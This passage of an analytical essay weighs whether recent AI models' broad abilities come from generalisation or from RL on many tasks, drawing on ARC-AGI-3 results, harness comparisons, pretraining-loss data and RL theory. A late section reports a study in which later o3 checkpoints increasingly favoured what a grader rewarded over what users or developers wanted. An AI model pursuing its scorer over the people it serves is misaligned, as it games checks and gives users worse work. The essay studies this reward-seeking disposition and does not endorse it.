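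Other recent models can hardly play. Grok 4.7 scored 10.05% in September, and Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 2.55% in November. Yet Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier benchmark in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. A model can evidently be good at inferring rules from examples but poor at finding them by experimenting, even when both tasks use coloured grids.

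### What went wrong in the spring

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports on 160 recorded attempts. Most often, the models noticed what an action did but not what it was for. In one game, Claude Opus 4.7 had learned by its sixth step that one key rotated a container and another dipped or poured paint, but it never combined the two actions to reproduce the pattern it was supposed to copy.

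The models also repeatedly mistook the games for familiar ones, including Tetris, Frogger and Sokoban. GPT-5.5 treated a game about key combinations as if it were Breakout and wasted actions testing that idea. This is good evidence for Karpathy's suspicion that models rely on what they have memorised in new situations.

The models could also pass a level while misunderstanding the rules, then carry the mistake into the next level. Opus 4.7 passed the first level of another game in 37 actions on the false assumption that a click teleported its character. The second level required it to push objects and match shapes, but it kept clicking the targets.

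However, some of these failures may have come from the harness. GPT-5.5 kept returning to theories it had already considered, as one would expect if it couldn't remember why it had rejected them.

### Two harnesses

OpenAI made that argument in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The standard harness gave the model no tools and no instructions except that it was playing a game and should win. It also discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again before each move from past moves and brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness deleted the oldest part.

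OpenAI changed two settings to keep Sol's private reasoning and to summarise earlier messages instead of deleting them (compaction). Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens.

The Foundation used a bare harness because it wanted to measure the model rather than the ingenuity of whoever built the software around it. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes a harness that researchers at Duke University developed using three public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of a fourth game, but the score stayed at 0% on a fifth. The Foundation concludes that such harnesses don't carry over to unseen games. Its example only partly supports this, because the harness worked on one of the two games the Duke team hadn't worked on.

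Later harnesses scored higher. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happened in the game, and use it to plan. They reached 99% on the public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, rerunning games with low scores and keeping the better result. NVIDIA (2026) reports raising Opus 5's score from 30% to 100% with its own agent system. These results depend on the harness as well as the model, and the harness may contain a good deal of human knowledge about how to approach this kind of game.

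Preserving a model's own memory is different because it adds no knowledge of the games. Chollet accepted this distinction, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He still ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark, but allowed general settings available to every customer, as long as testers report the settings and the cost.

ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in two setups and reports the scores in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In the standard harness, which let Astra carry forward only the notes it wrote, the score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed. In the "provider adapter", which preserves hidden reasoning and uses compaction, the score was always at least 96.7%.

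That lowest figure came with reasoning effort set to "none". There was little or no hidden reasoning to preserve at that setting, so most of the gain presumably came from better access to the history of the game. The result also complicates Yao's view that reasoning before acting is what lets a model cope with a new game, because Astra didn't need long hidden reasoning before each move, though it may still have reasoned in visible text.

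Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the like-for-like comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%. With reasoning preserved, the nearest comparison is 99.9% against 38.3%, though Sol's figure comes from the easier public games. The improvement from Sol to Astra is very large under either harness, so the dispute matters more for Astra's absolute score than for the trend. The adapter result seems the better guide to whether a model can learn an unfamiliar game, because people playing a new game also remember their reasoning from one move to the next.

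### How Astra played

In the adapter, at maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected that even models that had learned to finish the games would need far more exploration than people. It now describes the pattern as closer to all or nothing, because once a leading model understands a game's mechanics, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person.

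Astra's notes give some idea of how it did this. For each game, it invented a shorthand to record where objects were, what the controls did and which moves remained. In a game about adjustable mechanisms, one plan read "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where the first number in each step is the mechanism's colour. Opus 5 had already translated some games into algebra in July, but ARC Prize found Astra's notes unusually precise and dense.

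The testers also used a harness called PRO-LONG to give Astra a sandbox for running code, where it wrote its own tools for each game. In a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat, one for moving patrols, and one to check its predictions against what it saw. Unlike AlphaZero, Astra worked out the rules by playing, then wrote the search program itself. The human testers had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats these runs separately from its comparison with people.

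Efficiency here means taking few actions, and a model can think between actions for as long as its budget allows. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

Carmack asked whether a language model could learn to do well in an environment that was never in its training data. Astra's result is strong evidence that it can for small, turn-based puzzle games.

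### Had the models practised on similar games?

A developer could train a model on thousands of imitations of the benchmark's games without seeing the hidden ones. The Foundation calls this domain-specific overfitting, and it believes something similar happened with its older puzzles. While solving one of them, Gemini 3 Deep Think used the benchmark's usual numbers for the colours, although the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor the numbers. A developer can have a model generate puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, until a new test puzzle closely resembles ones the model has trained on.

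Claude Opus 5's jump on ARC-AGI-3 drew suspicion because Anthropic developed the model after the benchmark's format became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Anthropic hadn't explained the jump, and calls RL on similar puzzles a plausible cause. The best evidence comes from Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 improved on Witness too, but by much less than on ARC-AGI-3, and it only tied with Fable 5 and Kimi K3. In a puzzle with common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before making a move, but in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.8.

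Greg Kamradt, one of the researchers behind ARC-AGI-3, replied that one bad game could be an isolated lapse, since Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games despite scoring far lower overall. Ning agreed that Opus 5 had made some broader gains. Practice on similar games would probably produce this kind of uneven improvement, but the unevenness doesn't prove that Opus 5 had such practice.

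There is less evidence about Astra. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits advances in pretraining, RL and alignment. A footnote adds that the two harness settings don't specifically target ARC-AGI-3, but this leaves open whether the training data did. Running Astra on Witness, or on the 55 games reserved for the contest, would be a useful check, because many companies' models have now played the semi-private games through online services and the Foundation acknowledges a small risk of leaks.

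A specialised system can score around 70% without the broad abilities of a model like Astra. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the contest in December with 72.56%, using an open-source system that runs offline. The same group had won a preview in 2025 with 12.58%, by training a small network with RL to predict which actions would change the screen. The preview used only three hidden games, so the two scores aren't directly comparable.

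Even if Astra never practised on such games, we can't tell from its score how much RL contributed, and the same is true of the Pokémon runs. The closest evidence comes from the original ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. The Foundation found in March that base models still did poorly on them while reasoning models did well, which suggests that pretraining alone isn't enough, at least for these older puzzles.

### Chollet's changing view

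Chollet designed the first ARC puzzles in 2019 to separate intelligence from memorised skill. A forum post, *LLMs won't lead to AGI*, quotes his earlier argument that AI systems generalised extremely weakly and made up for it by training on a dense sample of everything they might meet. He argued that this approach must eventually fail because the world keeps changing. In *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* in 2025, he made the narrower claim that large-scale pretraining had stopped producing gains in "true generalization".

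By spring 2026 he had conceded more. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper, which lists him as benchmark designer, grants that reasoning models have some fluid intelligence, the ability to adapt to tasks they weren't prepared for. But it holds that they reason well only in subjects they know enough about and where a program can check the answer. It also says that highly efficient adaptation was still "well outside our reach", a gap the benchmark's games were meant to expose.

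Within six months a model had met the paper's criterion for beating the benchmark, which was to match human efficiency on games it hadn't seen. In its report on Astra, which Chollet reviewed before publication, ARC Prize calls the model "a noticeable step-function change" and accepts that it represents progress towards generalisation. ARC Prize doesn't accept that Astra is AGI, and had stated when it launched the benchmark that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI. The games have fixed rules, definite goals and a narrow format, whereas real work is often open-ended. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of language models, writes in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the symbolic notes are impressive but that nobody knows how robust the ability behind them is.

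### A longer game, with and without practice

Craftax is a better test of endurance than these puzzles. The player has to explore, gather resources and prepare for fights across nine floors. Researchers also train specialist agents on Craftax, so one can compare how much experience they and general models need to learn it. *Lessons from reaching level 6 in Craftax* (Daphne Cornelisse, September 2026) describes a specialist agent that reached 71% of the maximum return after 20 billion steps.

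Creus Castanyer and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra play a single episode with no training on the game, and it earned 51.4% of the maximum reward. That is nearly three quarters of the specialist's score, with a tiny fraction of the practice. GPT-5.6 Sol, using the same harness and also at maximum reasoning effort, averaged 15.8% over five episodes.

However, Astra had help from a harness that kept a compact memory of plans and landmarks and gave advice for the player's current floor. With a plain harness, Sol's score levelled off at about 11% however much it reasoned, so the memory and advice added roughly 5 points to its score. Astra may have gained more or less than that, and one episode is a poor guide to its average. Craftax is also a published research environment, so Astra may have known some of its rules from pretraining.

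How a game is presented also matters in older tests. On BALROG, a 2025 benchmark that collects established RL games such as BabyAI and MiniHack, language models had trouble with complex environments and with images. When Creus Castanyer and colleagues redrew four BALROG games as grids of characters, scores improved in several. Sol also did better in Craftax with the grid, scoring 11.4%, than with ordinary pictures, where it scored 3.7%.

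Newer general models also get better at games without training on the particular collection. On 303 of the researchers' text-based games, Qwen3.8-27B did better than the older and smaller Qwen3.5-4B in 270. Its average return was 0.436 higher on a scale from −1 to 1, and it finished episodes in about 24 turns instead of 73. Training the small model directly on 100 of these games had raised its return on new levels by about 0.31. The two gains come from different sets of games, but using a larger, newer model seems to have helped at least as much as training did. Most of the games in the collection are remakes of well-known ones, so part of the larger model's advantage could again be knowledge from pretraining.

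## Is the broad ability of today's models generalisation, or training on almost everything?

GPT-6 Astra learned dozens of new puzzle games about as efficiently as people do. Yet in the controlled experiments, training in one environment raised scores in others by only a few points on average. The coverage explanation would explain both results. It holds that each skill generalises only slightly beyond its training tasks, but that the leading laboratories train on so many tasks that almost every test is close to something the model has practised.

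Even a model trained on almost everything must generalise to some extent, because no list of tasks includes every request a user will make. A model that has practised with a hundred office programs may well be able to use another. It would struggle more with work unlike anything its developers thought to include.

### Paying for one skill at a time

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel argues that the breadth comes from training on almost everything. His evidence is that laboratories pay companies to build RL environments that teach models to browse the web or make financial models in Excel. A model that could learn on the job, as people do, wouldn't need to practise with every program it might use, so Patel concludes that the laboratories expect their models to keep generalising badly.

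A biologist told Patel that part of her job was deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that developers could easily train a model to do that. Patel objects that they would need another training run for the next laboratory's slides, and more for the hundred other small judgements in a working day. A person learns to make these judgements from experience and a few corrections.

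Barber and Denain gathered views from 18 people at environment startups and AI laboratories for Epoch AI's newsletter, and their account fits Patel's. Startups sell working copies of Airbnb, Excel or a Bloomberg terminal, with tasks that typically cost $200 to $2,000 each. Mathematics and coding tasks came first, and demand has since grown for office tasks such as filing expense reports and updating customer records. One founder said mathematics tasks are easy to make, but training on them doesn't transfer as well to other abilities. A researcher wanted tasks that draw on common skills, which suggests laboratories also hope practice on one task will help with another.

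Developers' spending on training tasks shows that transfer is too weak to replace direct practice, but not that it is absent. In the study of five agent environments, scores in the other environments rose less than a tenth as much as in the one the model trained in. Even if transfer were five times as strong, a developer who wanted a good shopping agent would still pay for shopping tasks.

Patel considers a similar reply, that teaching a skill once is cheaper than having the model relearn it for every customer. He accepts this for common tools such as browsers, but thinks most jobs depend on skills specific to one company. This is the strongest part of his case, because no startup can build training environments for those skills in advance.

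### Ten thousand years of practice

In *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) agree that RL on narrow tasks produces brittle skills, but they expect that RL on enough different tasks would not. Their company, Mechanize, builds RL environments, so it would profit if laboratories believed them.

Barnett and colleagues expect RL across thousands of environments to produce models that adapt quickly to tasks they were not trained on. They base this on the history of pretraining. Before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, developers got the best results by fine-tuning a model separately for each language task. GPT-3 had trained on so much varied text that it could do many tasks after seeing a few examples in the prompt.

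Barnett and colleagues estimate that RL is a long way from that scale. DeepSeek-R1 trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems, which would take a person about six years without a break at five minutes each. They estimate that using as much computing power for RL as for pretraining a leading model would require tasks that would take a person roughly 10,000 years. To supply these tasks, they propose "replication training", in which a model receives a detailed specification and has to write a program that behaves exactly like an existing one. Software is plentiful, and a scorer can compare the two programs' behaviour. They don't expect this training to make models good at managing or planning outside software.

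The two sides disagree about what happens as the number of training environments grows. If Patel is right, each new environment mostly adds the skills it contains, and models need separate training for every unfamiliar workplace. Barnett and colleagues' view implies that scores in environments left out of training should keep rising, until models need little or no training for new ones.

The evidence is mixed. In *Agent-World*, adding environments helped, but with diminishing returns. Zhu and colleagues got better results from a few well-chosen environments than from many. These experiments are tiny compared with 10,000 years of tasks, so they can't rule out Mechanize's prediction, but they show that adding environments isn't enough by itself.

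### Why the leading models can't settle it

The leading models have probably had more varied RL than any model in a published experiment, which should make them the best test, but their developers don't publish the training tasks. According to Barber and Denain, laboratories build some environments themselves partly to keep their priorities confidential, and sole rights to an environment cost four or five times as much as shared rights. Even the startups that sell environments often don't know how laboratories use them. Without a list of the training tasks, outsiders can't tell whether a test measures transfer to a new domain or performance on a kind of task the model has practised.

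A list wouldn't be enough, because one also needs the same model as it was before RL. In *CO-GRAFT*, Selvendran (2026) used both versions to study search agents that had gained up to 32 points from RL. Selvendran divided the agents' work into four jobs: reasoning, deciding whether to search or answer, writing the search query, and extracting the final answer. Either version can do each job, which gives $2^4 = 16$ combinations. Selvendran tested all 16, then credited each job with the average improvement from switching it to the trained version.

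Writing queries never accounted for more than 15% of the search agents' gain. In larger models, and in those that already formatted their answers well, less of the gain came from reasoning and more from extracting the answer. So a large gain in "search" can come mostly from skills other than searching. Only OpenAI could run this analysis on GPT-6 Astra.

### What OpenAI's loss record adds

OpenAI published one measurement that helps to separate the two stages. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that most AI techniques are only "harnessing" intelligence that comes from training a better predictor. He supports this with the log-perplexity of OpenAI's base models on a held-out sample of the company's own code. Log-perplexity is another name for the pretraining loss $L$. This number does not depend on RL, as Kaplan (2026) points out in Anthropic's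 reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives some of the values: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. In terms of $e^{-L}$, the typical probability given to the correct token, that is a rise from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the loss data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a paper for METR, which evaluates AI models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

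The slow period is more useful for judging RL. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) observes that pretraining loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came after pretraining. SemiAnalysis, an AI industry research firm, reports that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all used GPT-4o's base model. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3. They had roughly the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o's capability score was 127 and o3's was 149, and Lorica attributes much of the difference to RL.

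This is about as close as outsiders can get to comparing a leading model before and after RL. It is good evidence that training after the base model can add a great deal, but weaker evidence about RL in particular, because o3 also reasons at length before it answers. Epoch AI notes that heavier RL, written-out reasoning and more computing power per answer all arrived within a few months. The comparison is even weaker evidence of transfer, because a capability score would also rise if the RL tasks resembled the tests.

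The flat stretch in the loss record may be partly an artefact, because OpenAI switched to a larger list of tokens with GPT-4o. Each token then holds more text and is harder to predict, which could have hidden some improvement if OpenAI didn't correct for it. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suspects that the shape of the whole curve is a measurement problem, and Don't Worry About the Vase acknowledges that OpenAI had little held-out data. Neither doubt much affects the comparison of GPT-4o with o3 if they share a base model.

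Since February 2026, pretraining and RL have been improving together, so even this rough separation no longer works. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) objects that the faster fall needs no special explanation, because OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and the gains from two years of research then arrived at once. Whether gw is right matters for forecasting the next few years but makes little difference to the question of transfer, because either way OpenAI's 2026 models started RL from a much better predictor than o3 did.

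Pretraining and RL may not each have a fixed share of the credit. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) describes pretraining as giving a model knowledge, later training as letting it use that knowledge, and the harness as letting it apply it. If so, the same RL achieves more on a better base model. Shen and colleagues found this in chess, where the models that predicted human games best also solved the most puzzles after RL. Astra's ability would then depend on pretraining and RL in combination, and couldn't be divided into a part from each.

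Kaplan's reply to Pachocki also suggests that Anthropic expects more from RL. Lorica reports that Anthropic was concerned a limit on pretraining loss would encourage laboratories to get more out of RL instead. This concern would make little sense if RL could do little without a better base model.

One benchmark supports the coverage explanation more directly. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index of AI capabilities grew almost twice as fast from April 2024 onwards as in the two years before. The change came at roughly the time laboratories turned to RL. Progress sped up on three of the four measures Epoch AI examined, but not on an index based on WeirdML V2, a benchmark that gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. One explanation is that RL training hasn't focused on working under such restrictions. Coverage would produce this pattern, but the evidence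 comes from a single benchmark, and Epoch AI offered the explanation after seeing the result.

### What varied training favours

In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021), DeepMind tested the effect of variety on agents with no text pretraining. The agents trained in XLand, a simulated 3D world in which a program generates the terrain, objects and goals. After practising around 700,000 different games, they could earn at least some reward in every test level that a person could solve. They also played games they had never practised, such as hide-and-seek and capture the flag, reasonably well.

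*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) then introduced AdA, an agent for a version of XLand with hidden rules about what happens when objects touch. AdA had to discover those rules by experimenting. It got several tries at each new task and improved between tries about as quickly as people did, using only its memory, with its parameters fixed. Training on a richer set of tasks made it adapt better.

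Agents trained on a single Procgen game faced only new levels of that game, whereas the XLand agents coped with new goals and rules. That is good evidence for Mechanize's claim about variety, and it shows that language isn't essential. But every XLand task uses the same kind of world and the same controls, so the results don't show that an agent could do tasks outside XLand.

A recent theory helps to explain why variety has this effect. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), which Teun van der Weij and colleagues wrote with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, describes the pressures that make a trait more common during RL. A trait can be any measurable feature of the model's behaviour, such as checking its work. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) develops a related idea using the Price equation from evolutionary biology:

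$$\Delta \bar{s} = \mathrm{Cov}(w,s) + \mathbb{E}[\,w\,\Delta s\,]$$

$s$ is how strongly an attempt shows the trait, $\bar{s}$ is the average of $s$, and $w$ is the factor by which an update changes that attempt's probability. The first term is selection, the effect of making some attempts more common than others. The second is any change in the trait within the same attempt, which is zero when the trait is a fixed property of the text. Suppose 20% of attempts include a check and an update makes each of those 1.2 times as likely. The share with a check rises to 24%, and the covariance equals that increase, 0.04.

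A trait's covariance with success doesn't depend on whether the trait caused the success, so useless habits can spread too. *Trait Hitchhiking* trained a model with GRPO on school mathematics and tracked features of its internal activity. A feature's initial correlation with reward was associated with whether it became more or less common, but the size of the change varied between features.

Van der Weij and colleagues' framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments. Suppose 1,000 updates are spread evenly over 10 environments. Training then has 100 chances to reinforce a trick that works in only one environment, and 1,000 chances to reinforce a strategy that works in all of them. With 100 environments, the trick gets only 10 chances, while the general strategy still gets 1,000. If the trick helped 20 times as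 much as the general strategy on each use, training would favour it with 10 environments but not with 100.

This agrees with CoinRun, where agents learned the general skill only after training on thousands of levels. It also suggests that spreading a fixed amount of training over more environments weakens the skills specific to each one, because each gets less practice.

### A disposition can transfer too

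Checking one's work helps in many RL environments. Working out what the scorer will accept and producing that also helps in many, because every RL environment has a scorer. Van der Weij and colleagues give reward-seeking as an example of what varied training favours. The most general thing a model learns from RL might therefore be a tendency to pursue certain goals, rather than a skill.

Højmark and colleagues (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested for reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, using versions of o3 from different stages of one RL run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader rewarded one behaviour and its users or developers wanted another, then observed which behaviour it chose. Later versions chose the behaviour they had been taught the grader rewarded more often than earlier versions did.

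The researchers taught the model these beliefs after the RL, so the run can't have rewarded those particular choices, and something more general had carried over. In a benchmark, where only the scorer's preferences matter, such a disposition would look like ability, because it would make a model follow the required format, finish its answers and meet every stated requirement in any subject. Mehta and colleagues' trillion-parameter model improved similarly, by learning to finish tasks, though better working habits could explain that just as well. The difference between these explanations matters when a scorer and a user want different things, because the disposition then makes the model worse for the user.

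RL can also spread dispositions that developers want. OpenAI rewarded traits such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction in realistic scenarios, and found improvements across several alignment tests. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, repeated this with open data and OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss model. After 100 steps of GRPO, the model showed more of the traits in domains left out of training and was better at resisting prompts to adopt a hostile persona. Two other models improved much less. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their training data wasn't good enough for those models, or that newer models had less room to improve. So the transfer of dispositions, like that of skills, also depends on the model.

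### Work that no program scores

If part of a model's breadth is skill at satisfying scorers, that should show when people judge its ordinary work by hand. Epoch AI tried this with six recent models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), using tasks from its own research. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% against that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks.

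That 17-point gap between models with equal benchmark scores means that what the benchmarks measure doesn't carry over evenly to research work. The coverage explanation would predict this if the two companies' training tasks covered the benchmarks equally well but research work unequally. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. A program can't easily score any of these behaviours, so RL has had less chance to correct them.

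The same results count against the strongest form of the coverage explanation. An average of 65% or 82% on a small research group's private tasks is far from failure, and two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre. Skills from other training must have helped, unless Anthropic and OpenAI had trained their models on very similar work. The companies may have done so, since data analysis and report writing are common on the internet and among the office tasks that laboratories buy.
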